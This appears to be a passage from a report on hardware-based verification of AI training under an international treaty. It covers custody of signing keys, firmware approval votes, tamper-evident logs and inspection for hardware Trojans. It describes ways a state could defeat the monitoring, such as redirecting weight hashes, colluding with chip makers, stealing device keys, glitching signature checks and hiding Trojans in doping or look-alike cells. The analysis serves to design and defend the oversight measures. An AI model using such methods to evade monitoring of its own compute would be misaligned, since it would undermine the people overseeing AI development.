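A simpler way to apply the same voting rule is to give each party its own complete key and accept only certificates with at least t signatures. Petrie and Aarne give pseudocode that does this for firmware updates, counting valid signatures from different authorised parties until there are enough. Everyone can see who signed, whereas many threshold signatures look the same whichever holders took part. Rivals who may later want to assign blame would probably prefer separate signatures.

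Some of the technology for this exists. A draft standard from the Open Compute Project, through which companies share data centre designs, allows a device to have several certificate owners, each with its own root key. The ConnectX-9 has spare slots for customers' certificates. But the separate security chips that attest most components of Nvidia's switch trays come with certificates under an Nvidia root, and Nvidia does not support alternatives.

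Under a t-of-n rule, a signature requires t of the n key holders, so any t of them can together certify a fake chip, and any n − t + 1 can block a genuine one by refusing to sign. Raising t makes forgery harder but blocking easier.

| Rule | Who could certify a fake chip | Who could block a genuine chip |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2: two rival states | Both states together | Either state alone |
| 2-of-3: two rival states and an inspectorate | Any two of them | Any two of them |
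| 3-of-3: two rival states and an inspectorate | All three together | Any one of them |

Under 2-of-2 signing, neither state can forge a certificate alone, but each has a veto. If China installs 20,000 new chips, the United States can refuse to sign their certificates until China makes an unrelated concession. China can retaliate when American companies expand, which may restrain both sides, at least while both are buying chips. Revocation is a harder problem, because if it also takes both signatures, a prover that has stolen a device key from one of its own chips can refuse to revoke that chip's certificate.

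Under 2-of-3, the inspectorate and one state can outvote the other state if it objects without good reason. They can also forge certificates to frame that state, or block its chips. The two states can also collude, which matters to any other country that relies on the agreement. The scheme therefore depends mostly on the inspectorate's neutrality, but its staff will all be citizens of some country. If China thought they favoured the United States, it would see 2-of-3 as American custody of the keys.

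A treaty can require different numbers of signatures for different actions. Petrie and Aarne suggest this for different kinds of firmware update, and it could also apply to certificates. For example, certifying a chip could require both states' signatures, while any one of the three holders could suspend a certificate until inspectors had examined the chip. No voting rule protects the device keys, however. If a factory has kept a copy of a chip's secret, all the holders will certify the chip in good faith, and the copy will work as well as the original.

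### The internet's root key

Since 2010, the internet has relied on shared custody of one key, the root key of the domain name system (DNS). DNS translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and a chain of signatures starting with the root key protects the answers against forgery. ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the root key in tamper-responsive hardware modules at two sites, one in California and one in Virginia.

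Four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of the sites for a ceremony, where they use the root key to sign the working keys for a coming quarter. Each site has seven volunteers from various countries. Each volunteer holds the key to a safe deposit box containing a smart card, and it takes three of the seven cards to make a module sign. ICANN publishes the script, streams the ceremony and invites auditors. Seven other volunteers hold cards for emergencies, and it would take five of them to restore the root key from a backup.

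The February 2020 ceremony took place days late because a safe would not open and locksmiths had to drill through the lock. That April, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home, so several mailed their keys to ICANN's staff, who produced nine months of signatures in one session.

The ceremony shows that strangers can share control of a key for years with little trouble. But ICANN's volunteers are private individuals who all want the DNS to work, and both sites are in the United States, in buildings that ICANN's staff control. Each module also contains the complete key, so this is not threshold signing, and a module with a backdoor could leak the key however carefully the volunteers guarded their cards. Rival states would want at least one site each, and modules they had inspected themselves.

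### Comparing tables of public keys

States could also do without an authority key. FlexHEG devices need one another's public keys to set up encrypted links, and in one version of the design, each device looks up the others' keys in a local table. Normally the chip maker would supply the table, and Nvidia already supports offline attestation checks of this kind. For use between rivals, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party watching production publish its own table, so that third parties can compare them.

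An American observer, a Chinese observer and an inspector might each record every chip's serial number and public key in a table as the chip leaves the test bench. If their tables agree, the verifier can check signatures against its own table without relying on anyone's certificate. An entry that appears in only one table may be an attempt to add a fake, and an entry missing from one table may be an attempt to block a genuine chip. Inspectors can settle either dispute by finding the chip and reading its key again. Nvidia's switch trays use a type of key that takes up about 100 bytes, so a table of such keys for a million chips would take up roughly 100 megabytes.

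Matching tables show that everyone saw the same public keys, but they would also match if the factory had injected the private keys and kept copies. The method also works better for new chips. For chips already sold, observers would have to visit data centres to read keys from hardware that the prover has had to itself for years.

### How far one stolen key reaches

If every chip contained the same secret, a prover could open one of its thousands of chips and sign hashes for all of them, and the verifier couldn't work out which chip the prover had opened. Nvidia's certificate chain limits the damage more. A thief with a tray's device key can impersonate only that tray. A thief with a factory's intermediate key can certify fakes that seem to come from that factory, but Nvidia could revoke the key without affecting other factories' certificates. Certificates from every factory would be in doubt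 only if someone stole a key higher in the chain.

Designers may reintroduce shared keys to gain speed. In the flexHEG design, each device encrypts its outgoing data with a single session key, which it gives to every recipient. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who compromises one recipient could read the sender's traffic or forge messages in its name. They propose that the sender periodically use its own device key to sign a hash of its earlier hashes, so that recipients could detect a forgery afterward.

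When each chip has its own key, a thief can use a stolen key to sign only about as many records as one chip would produce without alerting the verifier. In Shavit's example, 10,000 chips each record a snapshot every ten days on average. Over 30 days the verifier expects about three records from each chip, and only about three of the 10,000 would produce more than ten by chance. The verifier would therefore notice if a thief signed hundreds of hashes with one chip's key. A prover who wants to falsify the records of 1,000 chips needs about 1,000 keys.

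Counters make even one stolen key harder to use. If the genuine chip signs record 58 and the prover uses the stolen key to sign a different record 58, the verifier will hold two validly signed records with the same number, which an honest chip would never produce. To avoid this, the prover would have to block the genuine record. But the verifier's server could answer each record with a signed receipt containing the record's hash, and issue only one receipt per number. The receipt for a forged record would not match the one the chip is waiting for, so the chip would stay frozen and the prover could not use it without also altering the firmware.

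Random snapshots make it hard to interpret a chip's failure to report, so Petrie and Aarne's scheduled "all OK" signals, which are intended to reveal tampering, are a useful addition. If a chip has to report every hour, the verifier knows within an hour that something is wrong, and if the signal includes the current record count, the verifier also learns how many records it should have received. Aarne and Petrie propose that devices log when they are switched off and that owners be required to explain the gaps. These measures catch a thief who needs the chip out of service for a day to extract its key, but a thief who already has the key can send the hourly signals from a laptop.

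### Receipts and append-only logs

A counter can show that record 58 is missing, but not who lost it. The prover may claim that the server's operator deleted the record, while the operator claims it never arrived. With a signed receipt for record 58, the prover can settle the dispute by proving that the operator received it.

The operator could still alter the archive later, or let the prover add something to it. An append-only log makes such changes visible, usually with a Merkle tree. The operator hashes every record, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left, called the root (unrelated to root keys). Changing, removing or inserting a record changes the root. With eight records, the operator can prove that record 3 is in the log by supplying the hashes of record 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. Anyone with record 3 can then recompute the root. For a million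 records, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 256 bits each.

Each day the operator signs the latest root and the number of records and sends them to both sides. Another short proof shows that yesterday's log forms the beginning of today's, unaltered. Suppose the prover learns in September that inspectors are interested in 14 March and wants a harmless model on record for that date. It can use a stolen device key to sign a hash with any date, but the verifier has had the March roots since March, and no proof will connect the new record to them. The verifier can't plant a March record to frame the prover either. If the two sides want an outside record of the roots, they can put them on a public blockchain. Petrie and Aarne propose this for a related purpose, to show that a piece of data existed by a certain date. A prover who planned ahead could still have logged a false hash in March.

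After the DigiNotar affair, engineers at Google proposed public logs of this kind for website certificates. The major browsers now reject certificates without receipts from these logs, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

A treaty could log device certificates in the same way, which would help with a problem that Petrie and Aarne raise about firmware approvals. A key holder can easily prove that it signed something, but proving that it did not would require evidence from every device that contains the key. If the treaty recognised only logged certificates, unlogged ones would be void, so nobody would need to prove whether the key holder had signed any. A state that suspected its rival of certifying fakes could check the log.

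A dishonest operator might keep two logs and show a different one to each government. It would then have to sign two different roots for the same day, and the governments could catch it by comparing the 64-character roots by telephone. They may prefer to keep the roots private, because the record count that accompanies each root would give outsiders a fair idea of how many chips a country is running.

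## Who writes and approves the firmware

Suppose chip 4817 generated its own device key, nobody has copied the key, both states have certified it, and the log contains every record the chip has signed. The prover can still get the firmware to hash an approved chatbot while the chip trains something else. For example, if the firmware looks up the weights in a table of memory addresses and the prover's training program can write to that table, the program only has to enter the chatbot's address. The device key signs whatever the firmware passes to it, so protecting the key does not prevent this.

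Firmware can mislead the verifier in other ways. It could skip a snapshot when it detects a certain program, or time its snapshots using a supposedly random sequence that the prover can predict. Any of these could be a backdoor or an ordinary bug, and even an expert reading the code may be unable to tell which.

### Secure boot, rollback protection and measured boot

A chip with secure boot starts from a small program in read-only memory (ROM), which nobody can change after manufacture. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026) explains that this program uses a public key fixed in the chip to check the signature on the next piece of firmware, which then checks the piece after it. If the prover writes its own firmware without the logging, the chip will not start it.

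The signature shows who approved the code, not what the code does. If the signer approves firmware that hashes the wrong memory, secure boot will stop anyone without the signing key, including the verifier, from replacing it.

An attacker with physical access to the chip may also get past the signature check. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the most common method: installing altered firmware and disturbing the chip's supply voltage at the instant it checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers defend against this by repeating important steps. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, also stores "yes" and "no" as the numbers 0x739 and 0x1d4 in its early start-up code. These differ in eight binary digits, so a single flipped digit can't turn a no into a yes, as it could if they were stored as 1 and 0.

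Secure boot alone would accept an old firmware version with a genuine signature. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number in secure memory and refusing anything older. Treaty firmware would need it from the start because, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* points out, chip makers have presumably already signed versions that don't log. The prover could also keep using an old version until just before an inspection and then update, so Shavit suggests that chips attest at an earlier date that they have installed the new one. But the signer chooses the version numbers, so rollback protection will accept a worse version 9 after a good version 8 and then prevent the owner from going back.

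Measured boot records which firmware runs but doesn't block any. Each stage hashes the next one before running it, and the chip reports the hashes in its attestation. In a scheme called DICE, the chip also combines the hashes with its own secret to derive signing keys, so altered firmware gets different keys and can't sign as the approved version. This keeps the prover from running version 7 while claiming to run version 8. But a hash on the approved list gives the verifier little assurance unless someone the verifier trusts has read the firmware's code.

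### When the chip maker is the author

Today the chip maker would almost certainly have to write, or at least help write, the logging firmware for an AI chip, because the designs are secret and secure boot rejects code that the maker hasn't signed. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia AI chip contains 10 to 40 small processors for tasks like chip management and security. Some of these processors run a system that reportedly has access to everything in the chip, including the memory controllers. Logging code could perhaps run there without new hardware, but auditors would find it harder to check than code on a dedicated guarantee processor.

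Under Shavit's rule, chip makers approve firmware by signing it, and they may sign only firmware that logs. The rule fails if a chip maker colludes with the prover. Shavit raises this problem in a footnote, adding only that increasing the verifier's confidence in the firmware may be important when the prover is a powerful state.

Between the United States and China, the verifier would have to assume collusion whenever the prover's own companies made the chips, because the prover's government could order them to cooperate and keep quiet. They could put a plausible mistake, such as the writable address table, into the firmware version that everyone approves, and tell only the prover's engineers how to use it. This would be harder to detect than signing a version without logging, which would show up in the attestation as an unknown hash.

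Shavit cites Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining with its graphics cards as a precedent for his signing rule. In 2021 the company began selling gaming cards designed to slow down when they detected Ethereum mining, because miners were buying up cards that gamers wanted. The limiter hindered miners for a while, but they eventually found ways around it. Nvidia wanted the limit to work, and the customers trying to defeat it had far fewer resources than a state. A chip maker that secretly sided with its customers would have no reason to fix the gaps they found.

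### One state refuses to sign a patch

The flexHEG proposal would take the final decision on firmware away from the chip maker. Its guarantee processor would accept new firmware only with signatures from a set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states. The factory would store the approvers' public keys in the processor during assembly. No such treaty system exists yet. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions work on a demonstration device built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, but the device was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

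Aarne and Petrie discuss several approval rules, designed mainly for agreements in which the firmware also restricts what chips may do. The rules look quite different when a serious flaw turns up. Suppose the three approvers are the United States, China, and a bloc of smaller states that votes as one. Every chip runs version 8, whose three-month approval expires on 31 May. On 1 March researchers discover that a training program can redirect the hashing, as on chip 4817. Engineers finish a patch, version 9, by 10 March, but one of the two big states refuses to sign it.

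An approver that refuses to approve an urgent patch might have a good reason, because a backdoor is easiest to hide in a patch that few people have had time to read. It might also want a concession on something else, or be exploiting the flaw that the patch would fix. The other approvers would have trouble telling these motives apart.

If all approvers must agree, version 8 stays in use until the refusing state agrees to replace it. Every prover now knows how to falsify its records, so everyone's records remain worthless until then. Aarne and Petrie favour consensus because it stops any group from using an update to impose its own political goals. They acknowledge that it makes changes slow and lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be.

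The firmware has an expiry date to make owners install updates, and a device whose firmware has expired locks down. On 31 May the refusing state's own chips would lock down along with its rivals', which should encourage it to negotiate. But Aarne and Petrie warn of an approver that has secretly learned to bypass the mechanism on its own chips. It could refuse every update, and the other countries' data centres would stop while its own kept running.

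They would therefore let some fraction of the approvers extend the life of the current version. If two of the three are enough, China and the bloc could keep the world's chips running past 31 May without the United States, or the United States and the bloc could without China. This prevents the lockdown but keeps the flawed version in use.

The fraction also matters after the quarrel is over. If one signature were enough for an extension, a state could sign version 9 in public and secretly extend version 8 for a few of its own data centres. Those chips could not detect that version 9 existed. One of the remedies Aarne and Petrie consider is to keep each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs, so that the approver can't approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

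A supermajority rule is the most direct way to keep one objection from blocking the patch. If any two of the three can approve firmware, version 9 passes despite the objection. But the same two could later approve a version that slows down a type of chip used mainly by the third. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to foresee this and demand enough votes to block any update. If approval takes six of nine votes, a state would need four to block an update, and two states with four votes each would both have a veto again.

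Even after winning the vote, the majority would have to wait for the patch to reach every chip. Version 8 remains valid for another 82 days after 10 March, and a state could put off updating some of its chips until the last day. Meanwhile, anyone could compare the two versions to see exactly what the patch fixed. Petrie and Aarne describe licences that a chip needs to keep working and that name a minimum firmware version. With monthly licences, the delay would be at most about a month. The licences can be delivered by any channel, even to a data centre with no outside connection. Shorter licences, however, mean more work for operators and give the issuer more opportunities to stop the chips.

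The 2024 flexHEG report also offers a fallback in which chips could always return to one permanently approved version with a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips may work together. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights. Here, it would make 31 May less frightening, because chips would drop to small-scale work instead of locking down. But the baseline only gives this protection if it is irrevocable, so if it also contains version 8's flaw, nobody can force owners to patch it. The baseline would also be very hard to build into early devices.

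The approvers might also try to limit future rules in advance. For example, the firmware could require two approvers for a patch that repairs a fault and all three for a new restriction. But a processor can't easily tell a repair from a restriction. A patch that stops programs from redirecting the hashes is a repair, yet it also removes something programs could do before. Aarne and Petrie consider it difficult to define a neutral rule precisely enough for a device to enforce. They find a ratchet more feasible, where updates can only make the rules more permissive, and leaving updates voluntary could be enough to create one. But a prover that benefits from the flaw would then never install version 9.

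If the faulty code is in ROM, the vote makes no difference, because every chip already sold will keep it.

Weight commitments allow a less drastic solution because the chips only have to report. Petrie and Aarne note that updates can be voluntary when devices are used only for attestation, since the attestation shows which version is running. For example, the verifier could announce that it will disregard records from version 8 after 1 April. A prover that considers the patch a spying tool could decline to install it, and its chips would keep working, but the verifier would no longer accept their records. Each side could then block the evidence without being able to stop the other's computing. It must still be possible to sign version 9 when the prover objects, so approval should require fewer than all three signatures. That is safer than it would be for firmware that can stop a chip, because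 neither side has to accept a version it distrusts. If the dispute continued, though, verification would lapse while training went on.

### What open source code can show

All these rules work only if approvers can judge what they are signing. Aarne and Petrie suggest building on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4 as promising examples. A guarantee processor could use them for its start-up, keys and operating system, though none was built to hash model weights.

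OpenTitan is the furthest along as a separate chip. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Nuvoton manufactures it, and Chromebooks containing it have been on sale since early March. Google expected to put it in its data centres later in the year. The design and firmware are public, and Google says developers run more than 40,000 tests on them nightly. Outsiders can also repeat some of the laboratory work. In its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC describes attacking the chip with lasers and monitoring it for leaked secrets, using a public catalogue of tests that the institute helped improve.

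Even when firmware code is public, someone must still sign it. OpenTitan's ROM checks the first changeable firmware against keys belonging to the "Silicon Creator", and that firmware then checks the chip owner's code. Google promotes ownership transfer as an alternative to co-signing that gives owners full control of their update schedule. This suits a laptop company, but under a treaty the owner would be the prover, and rivals would want co-signing restored.

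Caliptra is a design for a root of trust that chip companies build into their own data-centre processors. It is in production, and the CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that hosts it, announced version 2.1 of the hardware design in October 2025. Anyone may contribute to the design or use it. According to the CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), major technical questions go to a committee of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which decides by a three-quarters vote. All four companies are American. China would have no vote, though it could read the whole design and copy the project if it disliked a decision.

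Reading every line also doesn't guarantee that reviewers will find every flaw. MacDonald and colleagues built a system of AI agents that searches this kind of code for security flaws and tries to reproduce them. OpenTitan, Caliptra and a related project, OpenPRoT, are public and backed by some of the world's largest technology companies, yet their maintainers confirmed 64 of the system's findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. In one bug the study describes, Caliptra's firmware accepted certain commands without checking the sender's permissions or the memory address it supplied, so an unprivileged program could read or write memory that should have been off limits.

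The agents also missed many bugs. The system found 17 of 34 Caliptra bugs that developers had already fixed when it used Gemini 4 Argon, the stronger of two Google models, and 10 when it used the other. Five runs with the weaker model found 25 distinct issues, 16 of which appeared in only one run. A clean report from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that firmware is safe. Both rivals would presumably run better tools in secret, and either might keep a flaw for its own use instead of reporting it.

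But chips run a binary, which a compiler produces from the source code. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different binaries, for example because the compiler inserts the date. Developers can remove such differences to make the build reproducible. Engineers in both countries could then compile the published source of version 9 and confirm that their binaries have the same hash as the one awaiting signature. Petrie and colleagues expected chip owners to be able to compile updates themselves. Comparing hashes would expose a maker that published one program and shipped another, but not a backdoor in the source or one that both countries' copies of the same compiler had inserted.

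### What a proof covers

Formal verification goes further than reading and testing. Its practitioners write down exactly what a program should do, then write a computer-checked proof that the code always does it. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Its developers finished the first proof in 2009. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they have also completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors, including a proof that one program can't learn information from another without authorisation. On a guarantee processor, seL4 could stop the program that reads the weights from passing them to the program that sends messages.

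The seL4 proofs cover only the set-ups listed in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. None of these includes the kernel's start-up or the address translation that controls which memory attached devices can reach. A device that has to boot securely and sit next to an untrusted AI chip would need both. Release 17.0.0 of seL4 fixed faults in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs, some of them reported by the AI company Anthropic.

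Heiser (2026) explains that a proof about seL4's source code still requires trusting the compiler, which is probably buggy and may interpret the programming language differently from the proof. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* reports that researchers have removed this gap on two processor families, 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, by proving that the compiled code matches the source.

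Proving that logging firmware works correctly would also require specifying what it should hash, which is difficult. A requirement to hash the memory between two given addresses is easy to state and probably possible to prove, but a requirement to hash the weights is harder because every training program arranges memory in its own way. Firmware with the writable address table could be proven to meet the first requirement and still hash the approved chatbot for months.

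### Which code the chip is running

Even if both states have read version 9, compiled it to the same binary and proved what they could about it, they still don't know whether chip 4817 is running that binary. To find out, they have to request the chip's attestation, which is its report of the firmware it is running.

That answer is reliable only if the ROM measures the firmware correctly and no one else has the device's secrets. Under DICE, a maker that kept a copy of the chip's built-in secret could combine it with the hash of version 9 and sign as if the chip were running version 9. The chip might also run the right code and still give the wrong result if someone has changed its circuits.

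Inspectors could copy the firmware out of the device's storage and hash it. If the hash matched, they would know what was in storage, but the chip might have loaded other code into its working memory. They could also load weights they chose and see whether the chip reported the correct hash. But firmware can be written to work correctly only during a test. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted.

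## Checking a chip that a rival designed or made

Circuits can also work correctly during tests but not afterwards, because many hardware Trojans stay dormant until triggered by a rare event that ordinary use and testing almost never produce. In a monitoring chip, a triggered Trojan might leak the device key or make the snapshot times predictable. Until then, the chip hashes everything correctly, including any weights that inspectors load as a test. Other Trojans have no trigger and only weaken a defence, such as the circuit that detects tampering. Unlike bad firmware, a Trojan can't be removed with an update.

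Many companies could add a hardware Trojan to a chip. Designers license ready-made blocks, such as memory controllers, from other firms and send the finished layout to a foundry. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in these early stages of design and manufacture, and considers what suppliers could do if they colluded. Baker and colleagues point out that if a rival also designed the chip, the verifier must check the design for backdoors as well as checking the chip itself.

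*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) evaluated countermeasures from design through manufacture and found that none gives enough protection alone. Cankaya and colleagues cite this survey as a reason to avoid relying on jointly trusted processors at all. They list attacks such as malicious blocks from outside suppliers, changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon, and different silicon in a genuine-looking package. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and having neutral third parties carry them out. A guarantee processor would need the strictest checks, because every later check of the weights depends on it.

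### What a microscope can miss

The most thorough inspection destroys the chip. Technicians remove the packaging, grind or etch away the layers, and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. Software then compares the photographs with the design layout. Baker and colleagues say this may take too long to be useful, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across.

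Most logic circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made circuits from a foundry's library that each perform one simple operation. In a 2023 experiment by Puschner and colleagues, one team planted 40 mismatches among about 3.4 million cells on four chips, and another team searched for them by comparing microscope images with the design files. The second team missed some, all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features. All About Circuits reported that a speck of dust can also hide a whole row of cells.

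A sharper microscope would only partly help. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method of comparison and found every planted change. But all four cell libraries also contained cells that do different things and look practically identical in the images, and the 28-nanometre library had markedly more of them than the others. The researchers used such cells to design a backdoor in Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses, and this kind of inspection would not have revealed it. Designers can leave the look-alike cells out of a chip with almost no overhead.

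That remedy works against the attacker Dorschel and colleagues consider, who might be a single foundry employee swapping one standard cell for another in an honest design. They concede that no practical defence would stop a foundry that could change anything it liked. A foundry cheating on its own government's orders would have nearly that much freedom.

Such a foundry could change the doping, for example. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts electricity, and a Trojan that alters only this doping leaves the wiring unchanged. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, made such changes visible on a test chip, using an electron microscope and, separately, an ion beam. Huang (2023) nevertheless wrote, in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, that they would be invisible to most forms of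 inspection, including electron microscopes. The remaining obstacle to detecting them is mostly cost. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole chip at this quality would be extremely expensive and use up more samples.

All this favours a small monitoring chip made with an older process, whose larger features are easier to photograph. Scher and Thiergart note that a separate governance processor needs much less performance than the AI chip beside it, so an older process may be good enough. But Flashbots estimates that the choice between 28 and 130 nanometres can change a chip's cost twentyfold. It also warns that larger features are easier for an attacker to probe, and the prover would have years to try.

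### Finding a design both sides accept

Comparing sampled chips with one another would miss a Trojan in all of them, so inspectors need to compare the chips with a layout that they can trace back to a readable design. Engineers first describe a circuit in code that other engineers can review. Software turns this code into a list of connected cells and then into a layout, the set of images that the foundry prints on the silicon.

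Open-source chips often lack a published layout. OpenTitan, for example, publishes its design but not its layout, because foundries forbid customers to release layouts, which reveal details of the foundry's process. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process with published files was a 130-nanometre one from SkyWater, an American foundry. Without the layout, an outsider with a microscope can't confirm that a finished chip follows OpenTitan's design.

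Flashbots suggests that a foundry could give its confidential files to selected verifiers, who would publicly declare that a certain image matches the open design. Under a treaty, each state would want its own experts among the verifiers, so a Taiwanese or Chinese foundry would have to show its process to engineers from a rival country. The experts would also need software to repeat the steps from design to layout. The two largest suppliers of this software, Synopsys and Cadence, are American, so China would probably want to check their results with its own tools.

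Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to start with existing designs as a better-than-nothing standard and replace them later. Commercial security circuits are often closely tied to the maker's other proprietary circuits, so other manufacturers could not easily copy them. Open designs such as OpenTitan avoid that problem, but reviewers who arrive after the design is finished have to guess why the designers made each choice. In a joint design, reviewers can ask at the time and refuse to continue until they hear a good reason.

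This would take longer, and it would teach each side a good deal about how the other protects its hardware. A convincing reason for a choice also doesn't prove that the choice is safe, since one side may know of a weakness that the other hasn't discovered. Aarne and Petrie would therefore save the effort for the parts that need it most. They think experts can check the logic and firmware of an existing design fairly well, partly with mathematical proofs. The science of physical defences is less mature, so those may have to be designed jointly from the beginning.

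Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab planned to release its first hardware governance design profile in late 2026 and later support proof-of-concept systems. Scher and Thiergart estimate that adding a secure processor and a protective enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years.

Even with a trustworthy monitoring chip, the verifier would still have to check the rival's claims about its AI chip. Baker and colleagues warn that a designer could understate the AI chip's performance, which would undermine any attempt to account for the chips' computing time. Suppose a chip can do 1,250 trillion operations a second and its maker states 1,000 trillion. A prover could account for all of the stated capacity and keep a fifth of the real capacity for secret work. Verifiers could estimate the chip's real performance by comparing it with known chips. To measure it precisely, they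 would have to scan its circuits to count the operations it performs per clock cycle, then measure its clock speed separately, for instance from its electromagnetic emissions.

### Programmable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose owner configures its general-purpose cells into a circuit after buying it. Cankaya and colleagues plan to use FPGAs in their network device because they are commercially available and fast enough. An FPGA could also make it harder to target a Trojan, because the manufacturer doesn't know which cells will hold the key or compute the hash, and the owner can move those functions to other cells. Huang chose an FPGA for Precursor, an open-source handheld device, partly for this reason.

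But every FPGA also has fixed circuits, including those that load the owner's arrangement, and a Trojan in them could interfere with any design. The arrangement is a file that someone could replace, so rivals would have to approve and protect it like firmware. The largest suppliers, AMD and Altera, are American, so the United States has less reason than China to worry about the fixed circuits.

### Looking through the back of a chip

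Examining a chip under an electron microscope destroys it, so the chips installed in a data centre have never been examined this way. Huang's method, IRIS, inspects the chip that will be used, even when it is already soldered to a circuit board.

Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of roughly 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary digital cameras can faintly detect this light once the owner removes a built-in filter. Huang shines infrared lamps at the back of the chip and photographs the light reflected by the lowest layer of metal, using exposures of several seconds. The method works only if the packaging leaves the back of the silicon bare, as several common types do.

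Each pixel in Huang's images covers between 1.1 and 1.9 micrometres. A logic gate made in a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, too small to show up individually. But Huang can count the main functional blocks, and he expects to measure a memory block to within a few rows or columns even in a process below 10 nanometres. This should reveal a substituted piece of silicon or a large added circuit, especially if inspectors know what to look for from the published design.

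To catch smaller changes, Huang would combine IRIS with self-tests, in which the chip tests its own circuits and reports the result. A Trojan could recognise a self-test and supply the right answers, but that takes extra circuitry. Designers can make the answers depend on more of the chip's internal state, so that the circuitry needed to fake them becomes large enough to show up on camera. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of state would be enough at 28 nanometres, and that smaller processes would need more. An attacker might still scatter the extra gates across the chip, so Huang suggests measuring signal delays to make that harder. Flashbots regards proving a minimum size for a Trojan as an open research problem, and doubts that infrared could show subtle changes in doping.

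Huang compares IRIS with other methods. The table also draws on what Dorschel and colleagues and Sugawara and colleagues found about electron microscopes.

| Check | Destroys the chip? | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional tests | No | Wrong results under the conditions tested | Trojans whose trigger never occurs in the tests |
| Ordinary X-ray | No | The size of the silicon and its connecting wires | Nearly all of the circuitry |
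| Infrared (IRIS) | No | Functional blocks and large added circuits | Individual gates, doping, wiring in the upper layers |
| High-energy X-ray imaging | No | The pattern of transistors | Doping; it also needs a radiation source the size of a building |
| Electron microscope | Yes | Individual cells, and doping with special preparation | Some look-alike cells; any chip outside the sample |

Huang designed IRIS for owners who trust nobody else with their keys. In a treaty, it would suit a prover who suspects the verifier's hardware, because the prover has the chip and can photograph it at any time, while the verifier can do so only when its inspectors are present. The method also conflicts with tamper protection, since a protective mesh or layer of resin would, as Flashbots notes, cover the back of the chip. Inspectors could photograph the chip and then seal it, but both sides would have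 to watch it continuously in between to prevent a swap.

### Watching the factory

Aarne and Petrie propose joint oversight of the factory, with inspectors on site and machines locked to one agreed design. This covers some of the gaps that inspections of finished chips leave. They would also restrict access to the factory, install cameras, and check staff for links to intelligence agencies. Inspectors would image sampled devices, feed them unusual inputs, and try to trigger their self-disablement mechanism.

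An attacker would then have to alter production equipment while inspectors watched, put the backdoor into particular batches, and rig the lottery that assigns chips to testing sites so that those batches reached a site it controlled. It would still have to hope that no altered device was picked for the final sample. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips, and expect that attackers would find it easier to tamper with devices after delivery. To test the procedures, Aarne and Petrie propose publishing them and paying specialists, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them.

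They assume that a government will let a rival's inspectors into a chip factory. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists similar measures for whole factories, including on-site inspections to confirm that a factory makes only authorised designs. Making guarantee processors would be easier to supervise than making AI chips, because one production line in an older factory might be enough, and it could be outside both rivals' territory.

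Giving customers a random assortment of devices works best against small buyers. If 1,000 of a million devices are compromised, an accomplice who buys 10,000 at random should expect to get about ten compromised ones. A large state whose companies buy 40 per cent of the output should expect about 400, though ten may already be enough to steal a model.

Aarne and Petrie's sample of one finished device in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 1 per cent chance if there are ten. (Their footnote labels the formula, 1 − 0.999^n, as the chance that none is sampled, but then uses it correctly.)

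They also suggest that thorough imaging, the most expensive step, could cover only some of the sampled devices. If laboratories image one sampled device in ten, they image one in 10,000 overall, and a Trojan that no other test reveals has a nine in ten chance of going unnoticed even if it is in 1,000 devices.

| | Image 1 in 10,000 | Image 1 in 1,000 | Image 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching at least one of 10 compromised devices | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
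| Chance with 100 compromised devices | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Chance with 1,000 compromised devices | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Devices imaged per million produced | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If inspectors recognise only half of the compromised devices they image, their chance of finding one falls from 63 per cent to 39 per cent. A Trojan in the layout would be in every chip, so inspectors would photograph it even if they sampled only one. But if it consisted of look-alike cells, they would overlook it every time, so a larger sample wouldn't help.

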